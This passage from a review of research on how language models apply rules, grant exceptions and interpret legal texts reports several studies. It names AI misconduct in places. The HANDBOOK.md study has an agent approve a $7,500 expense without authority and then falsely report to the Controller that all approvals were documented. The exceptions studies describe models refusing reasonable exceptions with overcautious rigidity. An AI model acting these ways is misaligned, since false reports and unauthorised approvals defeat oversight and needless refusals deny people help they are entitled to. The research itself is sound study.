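The best values were 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.0 for Llama and 1.8 for GPT-4o. Even at these values, the models' ratings varied only about one-sixth to two-thirds as much as people's, and some vignettes got the same rating every time. A model like this can predict the average human judgment well without showing that people disagree, which is often what a user most needs to know about an unsettled case.

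Both a rule's words and its purpose affected the ratings given by people and by all four models. Breaking the rule's words raised people's ratings by 3.08 points on the old vignettes and 2.78 on the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.36 to 4.2 points on the old vignettes and 2.63 to 3.55 on the new. Defeating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points on the old vignettes and 2.42 to 3.2 on the new. So the models gave the words clearly more weight than the purpose in the old vignettes, but only slightly more in the new.

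### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The old vignettes were on the internet before the models' training ended, so a model could have been reproducing text about them from its training data. The new vignettes could not have been in that data, and the same two factors still affected the models' answers.

The difference between responses to the old and new vignettes is even better evidence against memorisation. Nunes and colleagues preregistered a prediction that people and models would treat both sets alike, but people relied slightly less on the rule's words in the new set, and so did every model. No model could have copied this difference from a published paper, because even the people who wrote the vignettes didn't know about it. The human shift was small, though (p = 0.036), and the argument would be much weaker if another sample of people failed to show it.

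The new vignettes also stay very close to the old ones. They use the same four rules and the same four kinds of case. For example, Derek's guide dog becomes Louis's service dog. A model that had learned the general lesson of the earlier experiment, or learned from some of the many articles about vehicles in parks, could do well on them without being able to handle an unfamiliar rule. The experiment makes it unlikely that the models were reciting answers, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a rule from an obscure corpus, where the purpose is hard to guess and nobody has written about the exceptions.

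Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with four smaller, more recent models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The new vignettes were online by then, so this experiment tested robustness rather than memory. They changed the system prompt and reversed the rating scale, and a rule's words and its purpose still influenced every model. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91, and never below 0.77.

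### Four seconds or fifteen

People who have to answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose than people who have to wait fifteen seconds. In the earlier human experiment, breaking a rule's wording raised the share of people who saw a violation by 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after a delay. Defeating its purpose raised that share by 39 points under time pressure and 24 after a delay.

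A model that answers with a single token does the same amount of computation however urgent the prompt sounds. Nunes and colleagues tested whether models would therefore ignore instructions about time, telling them either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for fifteen. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instructions. In cases like Derek's, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to reflect, and Claude 3 Opus did so 89% and 98% of the time. People also find fewer violations in these cases when hurried. But when someone had defeated only the rule's purpose, Claude found slightly fewer violations under time pressure, while people find more.

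The instruction affected all four of the smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the supposed delay. These effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the system prompt, while the effects of words and purpose did not. The human-like changes may come from text about people in the models' training data, but that can't explain the changes in the opposite direction.

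Modern models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Nunes and colleagues varied this *reasoning effort* in five models released by early July 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B. A rule's words and its purpose both affected all five models, and extra effort changed little. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort, and the words' effect on Claude Sonnet 5 fell by about an eighth between low and high effort.

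Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply the concept of a rule fluently, as people do, without having to work it out. They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, which mostly discussed the rule's words, even when the person had defeated only the rule's purpose. Purpose apparently affected the models' answers even though their reasoning rarely mentioned it. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to check a model's ruling by reading its explanation.

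### One cent over the limit

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) has the model make the decision itself. In one of the paper's ten scenarios, the model is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01, and the model must decide whether to buy it.

Each scenario had six levels of breach, so the flour could cost anything from $10.01 to $25. In December 2024 the researchers asked 303 Americans, each of whom saw one randomly chosen level of every scenario. Most people made exceptions for small breaches or for good reasons:

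| Policy | Case | People who refused an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 7.7% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone ahead has fainted | 16.7% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family has $151 | 20.9% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 40.4% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 90.6% |

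One participant explained the flour decision by saying, "It's the spirit of the request, not the letter."

The first five models tested were OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's Llama 3.2. They refused almost every time at almost every level. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, GPT-4o and o1 in 58 each, and Llama 3.2 in 54. A later version of the study added Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, three Gemini 2.5 models, and Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The Gemini models were more flexible than OpenAI's but still much stricter than people.

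DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues summarise the gap as the absolute difference between a model's refusal rate and people's, averaged over the combinations. It was 42.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 37.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the researchers ran most of the models at a temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. A model that always delivered the pizza at 10.01 miles would agree with the majority and still be 40.4 points away from the human rate. The temperature setting can't explain the gap in the flour case, however, where over 90% of people made the exception and the models almost never did.

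The majority's answer is also probably not always the faithful one. A welfare counsellor may have no power to waive an income limit, whereas a friend can forgive a cent. The models' refusal in the welfare scenario might therefore be what the corpus requires, even though 79% of participants would have handed over the food stamps. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may keep closer to policy than the lay people they surveyed.

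Posner and Saran (2025) found similar strictness in a courtroom setting. In *Judge AI*, they gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and precedent strongly affected the model. Posner later said in a lecture that the defendant's sympathetic qualities had slightly influenced the human judges but not the AI, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But ignoring sympathy is different from ignoring a rule's purpose, and many lawyers would call it a virtue in a judge.

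### Teaching a model to bend

Changing the prompt did little to make the models in the exceptions study more flexible. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, saying the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) narrowed the average gap between it and people only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

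Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained some copies of each model on people's yes-or-no answers to a scenario, and others on both the answers and people's explanations. They also tested the second group on scenarios it hadn't been trained on.

| Average gap from people, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
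| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 yes-or-no answers without them. Gemini, trained on 303 answers of each kind, did slightly better with the yes-or-no answers. Only GPT-4o's results support the claim in the study's abstract that explanations are critical. Even for GPT-4o the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. Its yes-or-no result covers four scenarios, while its result with explanations covers those four and a fifth about flour.

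The models had learned something about which breaches people consider serious, and not only to say yes more often. The researchers tested this by shuffling the six levels, so that a model's answers about $25 flour might be compared with people's answers about $11 flour. A model that had only become more lenient would match people about as well after shuffling as before, but the correct order gave a much better match.

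Some of the improvement may still come from the temperature settings. The fine-tuned models ran at their default temperature and the originals mostly at zero, so the fine-tuned models gave more varied answers. That variation by itself brings a refusal rate closer to that of a divided population. When the researchers also set the temperature to zero for the models trained on yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o refused 54.2% of the time and Gemini 61.7%, but both were still far more flexible than the originals.

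Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar result from GPT-4o with a more detailed prompt. The prompt tells the model to separate the user's goal from the stated rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the harm of following it with the harm of breaking it, and then justify a decision. The model gave the answer Khan had marked correct in 19 of 20 scenarios with this prompt, 16 with a plain question, and 15 with chain-of-thought prompting. The detailed prompt's one miss was a request to switch off a smoke detector for fifteen minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked "yes" as correct, but the model refused on safety grounds, and Khan ended up preferring its answer.

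Twenty scenarios are too few to show much, especially when one author chose the correct answers. The result for the plain question is perhaps more interesting. Without special help, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan wanted in 80% of his scenarios, but it hardly ever made an exception in those of DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, so how strictly it follows a rule must depend a good deal on the case.

### Breaking a rule and deserving an exception

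The two main studies can both be right because they asked different questions. The people who bought the flour presumably knew that $10.01 is more than $10, but they thought they should buy it anyway. Nunes and colleagues asked only whether someone had broken a rule, and on that question the models were not especially lenient. At least 89% of the time, Claude 3 Opus answered that people like Derek had broken the rule. A model can treat Derek as less of a rule-breaker than Joe, which shows sensitivity to purpose, and still turn them both away.

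The answer format makes the contrast look sharper. A model that rates a case 5 out of 7 shows some doubt, but if a researcher asks it for a yes or no at a temperature of zero, the answer is a refusal every time, with no sign of that doubt.

The studies also gave the models different information and different roles. The vignettes state the rule's purpose, while the flour task doesn't explain why the friend said $10 and has the model spend someone else's money. GPT-4o explained its refusals by citing the friend's instructions and trust. This resembles one of Schauer's reasons for following a rule even when the result is bad, which is that the decision belongs to someone else. On this explanation, the model may identify the purpose correctly but treat itself as having no authority to act on it.

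Differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-4o. But nobody seems to have published a rerun of the exceptions study on 2026 models, and related tests of newer models have mixed results. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules, and its cases include a parent who wants to bring a child's motorized wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), by contrast, reports that extra details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking a moral rule.

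The strength of a rule's wording also affects whether at least some models comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the verb in a regulation. At the lowest level of enforcement, Grok complied every time when the verb was "expects" and 8% of the time when it was "recommends", while GPT-OSS complied every time with either verb. A friend's instruction "not to pay more than $10" also sounds binding, so some of the refusals may reflect how the models read that wording rather than a general attachment to rules.

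More flexibility would not always be an improvement. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested models as agents carrying out long tasks with office software under a written handbook. In one task, expenses over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. The only approval for a $7,500 item came from the analyst who had spent the money. The model decided that the analyst was the Controller, cleared the item, and then told the real Controller that every large expense had documented approval.

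Researchers could test the explanations for the flour case by asking the same model three questions: whether buying the flour breaks the friend's instruction, whether the friend would want it bought, and whether the model would buy it. If it answers yes, yes and no, the model understands the purpose but does not think it may act on it. Telling it that the friend trusts its judgment should then change the last answer. If it answers that the friend would rather have no flour, it has misjudged the purpose, and explaining the purpose should help more than giving it permission. Researchers should also record the probability of each answer, so that they don't mistake a slight preference for certainty. They would need to include cases in which the limit should hold, such as when the friend sent exactly $10 in cash and the shop does not give credit.

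## How consistent are models in unsettled cases?

A model that refuses to buy the $10.01 flour every time may have a strong preference for refusing or only a slight one. Researchers have tried to measure how firm such answers are by asking one model the same question again, rewording the question, and comparing different models. A model's answers can be consistent on one of these tests but not on another.

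### Twenty tries at the same case

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They used 500 decisions in which a panel of three US federal appeals judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three other models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at a temperature of zero.

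A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. In a smaller test at a temperature of 1, o1 was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. All four models are now long out of date.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the same token for the same input, so any variation is surprising. Outsiders cannot inspect these models, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest likely causes. Computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, and a cloud service may send identical requests to different machines. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and one changed word early in a long legal analysis can lead to a different conclusion.

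The percentages also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives its less common answer with probability $q$, the chance that 20 runs include both answers is

$$1-(1-q)^{20}-q^{20}.$$

This is 64% when $q$ is 0.05 and 18% when $q$ is 0.01. A model that changes its answer one time in twenty will therefore usually count as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many of the questions on which they were counted as unstable.

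A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently, which fits Hart's view that competent reasoners can reach different answers in unsettled cases. In one case about commercial advertising, the law allowed a restriction on speech only if it was no more extensive than necessary. A model upheld the restriction when it found that this standard was met, and ruled the other way when it found that it was not.

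Asking these models the same question twice would not reliably reveal that the law is unsettled. All 500 cases had divided the judges, but Claude gave the same answer all 20 times in nearly nine out of ten of them. The models also tended to give unstable answers on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, more than the 11 or so expected by chance, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the instability seems to have come from the particular model rather than from the case.

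### The same question in other words

Variation caused by a question's wording is a more practical worry than variation between repeated answers, because the person asking can choose the wording. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor whose policy covered "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline, and a child was later hurt on it. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court described asking chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads. In a criminal case later that year, he asked about the phrase "physically restrained". According to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*, he entered the same prompt twice and got slightly different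 answers.

*Prompting from the bench* tested Newsom's argument on 138 short scenarios about insurance. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and the question is whether that includes a GPS device damaged in an accident. The study asked GPT-4 and 14 smaller or less heavily trained models about each scenario, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the customer was covered, and some asked whether the customer was not covered. Others offered two options in either order, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage.

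In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one of the nine versions of the question changed the answer. This count makes the models look less consistent than they were, because a single differing answer was enough, and one version asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But that confusing version wasn't the only source of inconsistency. Even without the four versions that caused the most reversals, models gave the same answer to all five remaining versions in only a third of the combinations. Asking the largest Llama model whether it agreed that the customer was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, changed the share of "covered" verdicts by about 45 percentage points.

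The study also compared the models with people, using about 30 human answers to each scenario. GPT-4 did best, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question, meaning its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the customer was covered. Its answers could still differ greatly from people's. In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

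*Prompting from the bench* concludes that such models are not fit to tell judges what words ordinarily mean, while other researchers report that models track human judgment well. The results differ less than these conclusions suggest. An $R^2$ of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, compared with about 0.91 in the study of guide dogs and parrots. That study used only four familiar rules and averaged many answers, whereas the insurance scenarios came from 46 different policies and most of the models had little training beyond predicting text. *Prompting from the bench* chose these models deliberately, because Newsom argued that a huge amount of text is enough.

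Researchers also disagree about how much agreement with laypeople is enough. Eric Martínez (2025) asked GPT-4 about terms from decided American cases and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them, or 83% where the laypeople had a clear majority. *Prompting from the bench* also reports 83% for GPT-4, after using the human answers to help set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. Martínez considered GPT-4's result respectable because courts matched lay opinion no better. *Prompting from the bench* argues that a judge should not rely on a tool that is wrong about one time in six and gives no reliable warning.

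In a newer experiment, Dawson Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar insurance scenarios. *Prompting from the bench* reports that, with reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers stayed fairly stable when the wording changed but still matched human judgments poorly. Better models may therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate, which would make their errors harder to notice.

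### What a judge could learn from a chatbot

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. Companies don't design chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, and the text they learn from is not a fair sample of how people talk. Waldon and colleagues also showed that subtle changes to a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, could reverse the answer. They would allow a judge to use a model to look for arguments about meaning that the lawyers had missed.

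Engel and McAdams are more hopeful, but they do not recommend relying on a single reply. They ran each prompt 100 times because they think the spread of replies is more useful evidence than the one reply a model ranks highest. That spread can decide who wins an insurance case, because courts read an ambiguous term in favour of the insured (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). If ordinary readers are evenly divided about whether a trampoline is landscaping, the contractor has a good argument that the policy covers him. A chatbot that answers with a confident "no" leaves out that disagreement, which is the most important fact.

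One hundred replies from one model can't be treated as the answers of 100 readers, because their spread depends on the temperature and the wording of the question as well as on the term. If a model changes its answer because of a double negative, a judge learns about the model but not about the meaning of "landscaping". Variation that persists across several plain wordings and several models would be better evidence of ambiguity, but it would still need checking against what people say.

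### Four models and a returns policy

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat their own answers and whether they agree with each other, using newer models and Amazon's real returns policy. They built 40 return requests around ambiguities in the policy, such as the requirement that most goods be in "original or unused condition". In one, a customer wants to return headphones he tested for two hours, a wall adapter he used once and a laptop cover he never opened. He has already been warned about returning too much.

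A second model played the customer with one of ten personalities, for a total of 400 scenarios. The model under test talked to the customer, looked up the order and chose what to do. Each conversation could end in one of seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to a human agent, or the customer giving up. Borkakoty and colleagues tested four models on all 400 scenarios and ran each model three times on a sample of 98. The table shows how often two conversations about the same scenario ended the same way.

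| Comparison | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% |
| Models from different developers, on average | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

If each conversation had ended at random, with each of the seven outcomes as likely as it was overall, two conversations would have matched about 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other hardly more often than that, even though OpenAI made both, and GPT-OSS-120B did not agree with itself much more often. The newer GPT-5 was no more consistent with itself than GPT-4.1 was.

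The four models all reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the 400 scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Borkakoty and colleagues compare the 4.2% with how often models agreed with themselves. This exaggerates the contrast, because four answers are much less likely to match than two. If the outcomes had been random, all four would have matched about 1.5% of the time.

The experiment makes the models look less consistent than they would be in an ordinary shop, mainly because the researchers chose the tasks partly for their instability. They ran one model three times on each of 60 candidate tasks, then kept the 35 that produced different outcomes and only five that did not. The simulated customer also varied from run to run, so the agent was not always answering the same conversation. The experiment has no set of clear-cut returns for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much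 of the disagreement comes from the policy's ambiguity and how much from the models' general inconsistency in long conversations. Clarifying the policy improved most of the models' quality scores, but the researchers do not report whether it made the models agree more.

The customer's personality had a detectable but very small effect. More extraverted and more neurotic customers did slightly better, and more agreeable ones slightly worse, but the largest of these correlations was 0.109, which explains about 1% of the variation. The agent's assigned personality mattered more. All four models refused most often when told to be direct and least often when told to be very helpful, partly because the description of the very helpful agent allowed it to bend small rules.

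Only 16% of the conversations ended with escalation to a human agent. In most of the others, the model chose one reading of the policy and acted on it. Human annotators who worked on ten of the tasks also found them difficult. They marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per task as plausible and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten. The variation in the models' answers therefore partly reflects a real range of defensible answers, but it also means that two customers with the same headphones may be treated differently.

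### Disagreement as a test of the rules

If several models have learned from the same rules and still disagree, the rules may be at fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to look for defects in model specifications. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained.

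Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values, and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement:

$$D=\max\left(\mathrm{SD}(\text{scores for value 1}),\ \mathrm{SD}(\text{scores for value 2})\right)$$

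If half the models scored 5 on a value and half scored 2, for example, the disagreement measure $D$ would be at least 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. Most of the models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification, and went by the majority verdict. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Five very different answers should include at least one that complies, so if none does, the specification may make compliance impossible. In one such conflict, the specification told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also set restrictions meant to prevent harm. Answering a risky but possibly legitimate research question broke the restrictions, while refusing broke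 the instruction to assume good intentions.

Disagreement between models is linked to defects in the specification's text, but only loosely. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model passed in about 90% of cases. In one example, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some also offered safer advice on self-defence, a choice the specification left open without contradicting itself, and the judges found all the answers compliant.

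Models that agreed with one another did not necessarily comply with the specification. All the OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach because the specification required models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, and included a similar example in which models should help a tobacco company. Someone else might argue that the specification's requirements for factual accuracy justified the refusal. That disagreement would mean the specification leaves the case unsettled, even though all the models responded the same way.

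Like the models they were judging, the judges disagreed about how to apply the specification. Any two judges agreed on roughly 70% of answers, and their overall agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. If a single judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%. In one case, they disagreed about whether a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change was factually inaccurate or merely incomplete. Zhang and colleagues treat disputes like this as a guide to which passages of the specification need clearer drafting.

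### Four valid rulings

The four Sunni schools of Islamic law disagree on some rulings, and these disagreements are not drafting errors. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 questions to test which school's ruling a model gives when no school is specified. Each question has four options, one ruling from each school. One question is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian, which only the Hanafi option allows.

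A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came very close to this. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling in 35.6% of its answers, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling in 32% to 33% of theirs. Abdelaal and colleagues report that, after correcting for the number of models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a statistically significant preference (chi-squared = 16.06). This result doesn't fit their other figures. If GPT-5.1 gave 800 valid answers, 35.6% for one school implies a chi-squared value of at least 48, which would be very strong evidence of a preference. The percentages may describe fewer answers, or one of the calculations may be wrong.

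The test is also an imperfect measure of which ruling a model prefers. In the marriage question, a model that believes the marriage is invalid has to choose among three options that all give that ruling, and its choice may depend on how they are phrased. The models could answer only with a letter, so they could not reply, as a careful teacher would, that the schools differ and that the woman should follow her own.

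An even spread across the schools is also a strange goal. A Hanafi jurist normally gives the Hanafi ruling, and many jurists disapprove of picking rulings from different schools case by case. A model that picks each school a quarter of the time looks unbiased in the totals, but it gives a Maliki questioner her own school's ruling only about once in four questions. At temperature zero, it may well give her the same ruling whenever she repeats a question, so she would have no reason to suspect that another question would get a Hanbali answer.

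### Steady answers and arbitrary ones

Disagreement between models is an accurate sign of an unsettled case only if the models disagree where the authorities do. The study of 500 appeals suggests that they often don't. GPT-4o matched the court's decision 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, all close to chance (50%). But the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time. Given their accuracy, GPT-4o and Claude would have agreed on only about half of their answers if their mistakes had been independent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. In either case, a lawyer who gets the same answer from a second model has less reason to trust it than she may think.

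Claude 3.5 was much more consistent than the other two models, but no more accurate than GPT-4o. In *Prompting from the bench*, three of the small models gave the same verdict on all 138 insurance scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers did not depend on the facts. A developer can make almost any model look consistent by storing its first answer and repeating it. If Judge Shull had tossed his coin once and applied the result to every similar custody case, his decisions would have been consistent, but he would still have had no reason for them.

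Variation is nevertheless a fault when a model decides people's cases. If two customers return the same headphones in the same condition and only one gets a refund, the other has a fair complaint, even if a good argument supports each result. A model that only gives advice can be consistent more easily, by describing the disagreement every time.

Courts also make choices that could have gone the other way, as the judge did in case C of the trade secrets example. Her choice was acceptable because she had authority to make it, gave reasons that others could criticise, and published the result so that people could rely on it or appeal. A model's refusals of used headphones meet none of these conditions, however consistent they are. The retailer could meet them by deciding whether two hours of testing counts as use and writing the answer into its policy.

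## Can models reason from decided cases to new ones?

A model can give the same answer to a new case every time and still reason badly. It may not know the earlier rulings, or it may know them but misapply them to the new case. Researchers who grade only the final answer can't easily tell these faults apart. Most tests of analogy also use cases with known answers, because those are much easier to grade.

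### Reasons and recall in Islamic law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2025, on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts and seven schools of Islamic law. The prompts included a book's title, author and school, and often a page number, but not the text of the page. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers against an expert's reference answers.

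Two of the 13 tasks test the parts of a qiyas (an argument by analogy). In one, the model must find the reason for a ruling, for example why a Hanafi work invalidates the sale of "one of two garments" (the parties may quarrel about which). In the other, it applies a principle to new facts, such as whether the rule against selling what you do not own covers a car the seller plans to buy next week. Other tasks test exact recall, such as which jurists an author mentions or what conditions he sets for a contract. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers when the prompt included worked examples.

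| Model | Finding the ratio (63 questions) | Applying an analogy (12) | Naming jurists the author cites (83) | Listing conditions (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.8 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.6 | 58.3 | 34.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.2 | 58.3 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 | 50.0 | 19.3 | 8.8 |

All nine models were better at finding ratios than at either kind of recall. There were only twelve analogy questions, so those scores mean very little. Llama 3.1 8B, a very small model, tied with GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten right without worked examples but only seven with them.

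GPT-5 had the best overall score, with 67.65% correct and 21.25% hallucinated. These figures give each task equal weight, so five questions comparing the schools count as much as 267 about whether a book covers a topic. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 got about 77% right. That figure may overstate its ability, since even Llama 3.1 8B got 98% on the 267 questions, probably because the right answer was nearly always "yes". The marking rules count every wrong answer as hallucinated, as well as partly right answers with invented details.

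The total also includes 51 questions with a false premise. One states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 premises, GPT-5 accepted 9 and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. The study's abstract says that six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but its detailed results show five. Only six of the premises misstate a legal condition. The other 45 misstate a book's author, school or date, so they mostly test knowledge of the literature.

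### Does fluency hide ignorance?

Elmahjub and colleagues think that the models' fluent general reasoning hides a lack of textual knowledge. A model can explain a ruling by talking sensibly about usury and uncertainty, without knowing the book the ruling comes from. When it has to list exact conditions, it makes up plausible ones to fill the gaps. They add that worked examples raised few models' scores by much, as one would expect if the models had never learned the texts, since an example can show what an answer should look like but can't teach the contents of another book.

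This is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the marking. An answer counted as correct only if it included every core element, and a list of conditions has more elements than most explanations. If a model knows each element with 90% reliability, independently of the others, it will give a complete list of six conditions $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time and a complete two-part explanation $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the time. GPT-5 scored 47% and 78%, a similar gap, so its scores don't prove that it knew the reasons better than the conditions.

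The study's main illustration, which concerns *salam*, is also doubtful. In a *salam* contract, the buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. The question was which conditions Abu Hanifa set for it, according to al-Quduri's manual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the availability of the goods and the place of delivery, and Elmahjub and colleagues marked both as inventions because the reference answer has neither. But the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi commentary that draws on al-Quduri, lists the place of delivery as Abu Hanifa's seventh condition, for goods that are costly to carry. It separately requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery. Claude's list was incomplete, but those two conditions were probably not inventions.

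A high score for finding ratios would not show that a model could work out a new one either. The books state many of these reasons and later works repeat them, so a model can memorize a ratio just as it can memorize a list. Even the question about the car puts a modern object into an old case. In the hadith behind the rule, a merchant asks about selling goods he does not have and then buying them in the market. These questions mostly test whether models can reconstruct rulings and reasons that jurists settled long ago.

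### Supplying the text

One way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to give the model the relevant passage. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) do this for 417 of the 3,465 questions in their test, IslamicTurathBench. Another 772 are open questions with no passage, and the rest are multiple choice. They ran the test on ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than the models in IslamicLegalBench. A model that does well with the passages and badly without them probably lacks knowledge more than the ability to use it, although the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

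The hardest level of Gaben and colleagues' questions is supposed to include deriving rulings for new cases, but they required every question to have a determinate answer or, for 32 of the open questions, a fixed list of acceptable ones. Where scholars disagree, the question names the author, source or school whose view the model should give. Naming the authority makes marking fairer, but it replaces an unsettled question with a settled one about what that authority held. The law questions also come only from books by Shafi'i authors, so they can't show how a model would choose between schools.

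Before the formal test, experts rechecked 462 questions that trial runs had flagged, for example because two leading models had scored badly on them. They corrected 112 of these, including 12 multiple-choice questions that had the wrong option marked as correct. A mistake like the doubtful answer about salam is therefore unsurprising, even in a test that experts wrote.

### Telling two cases apart

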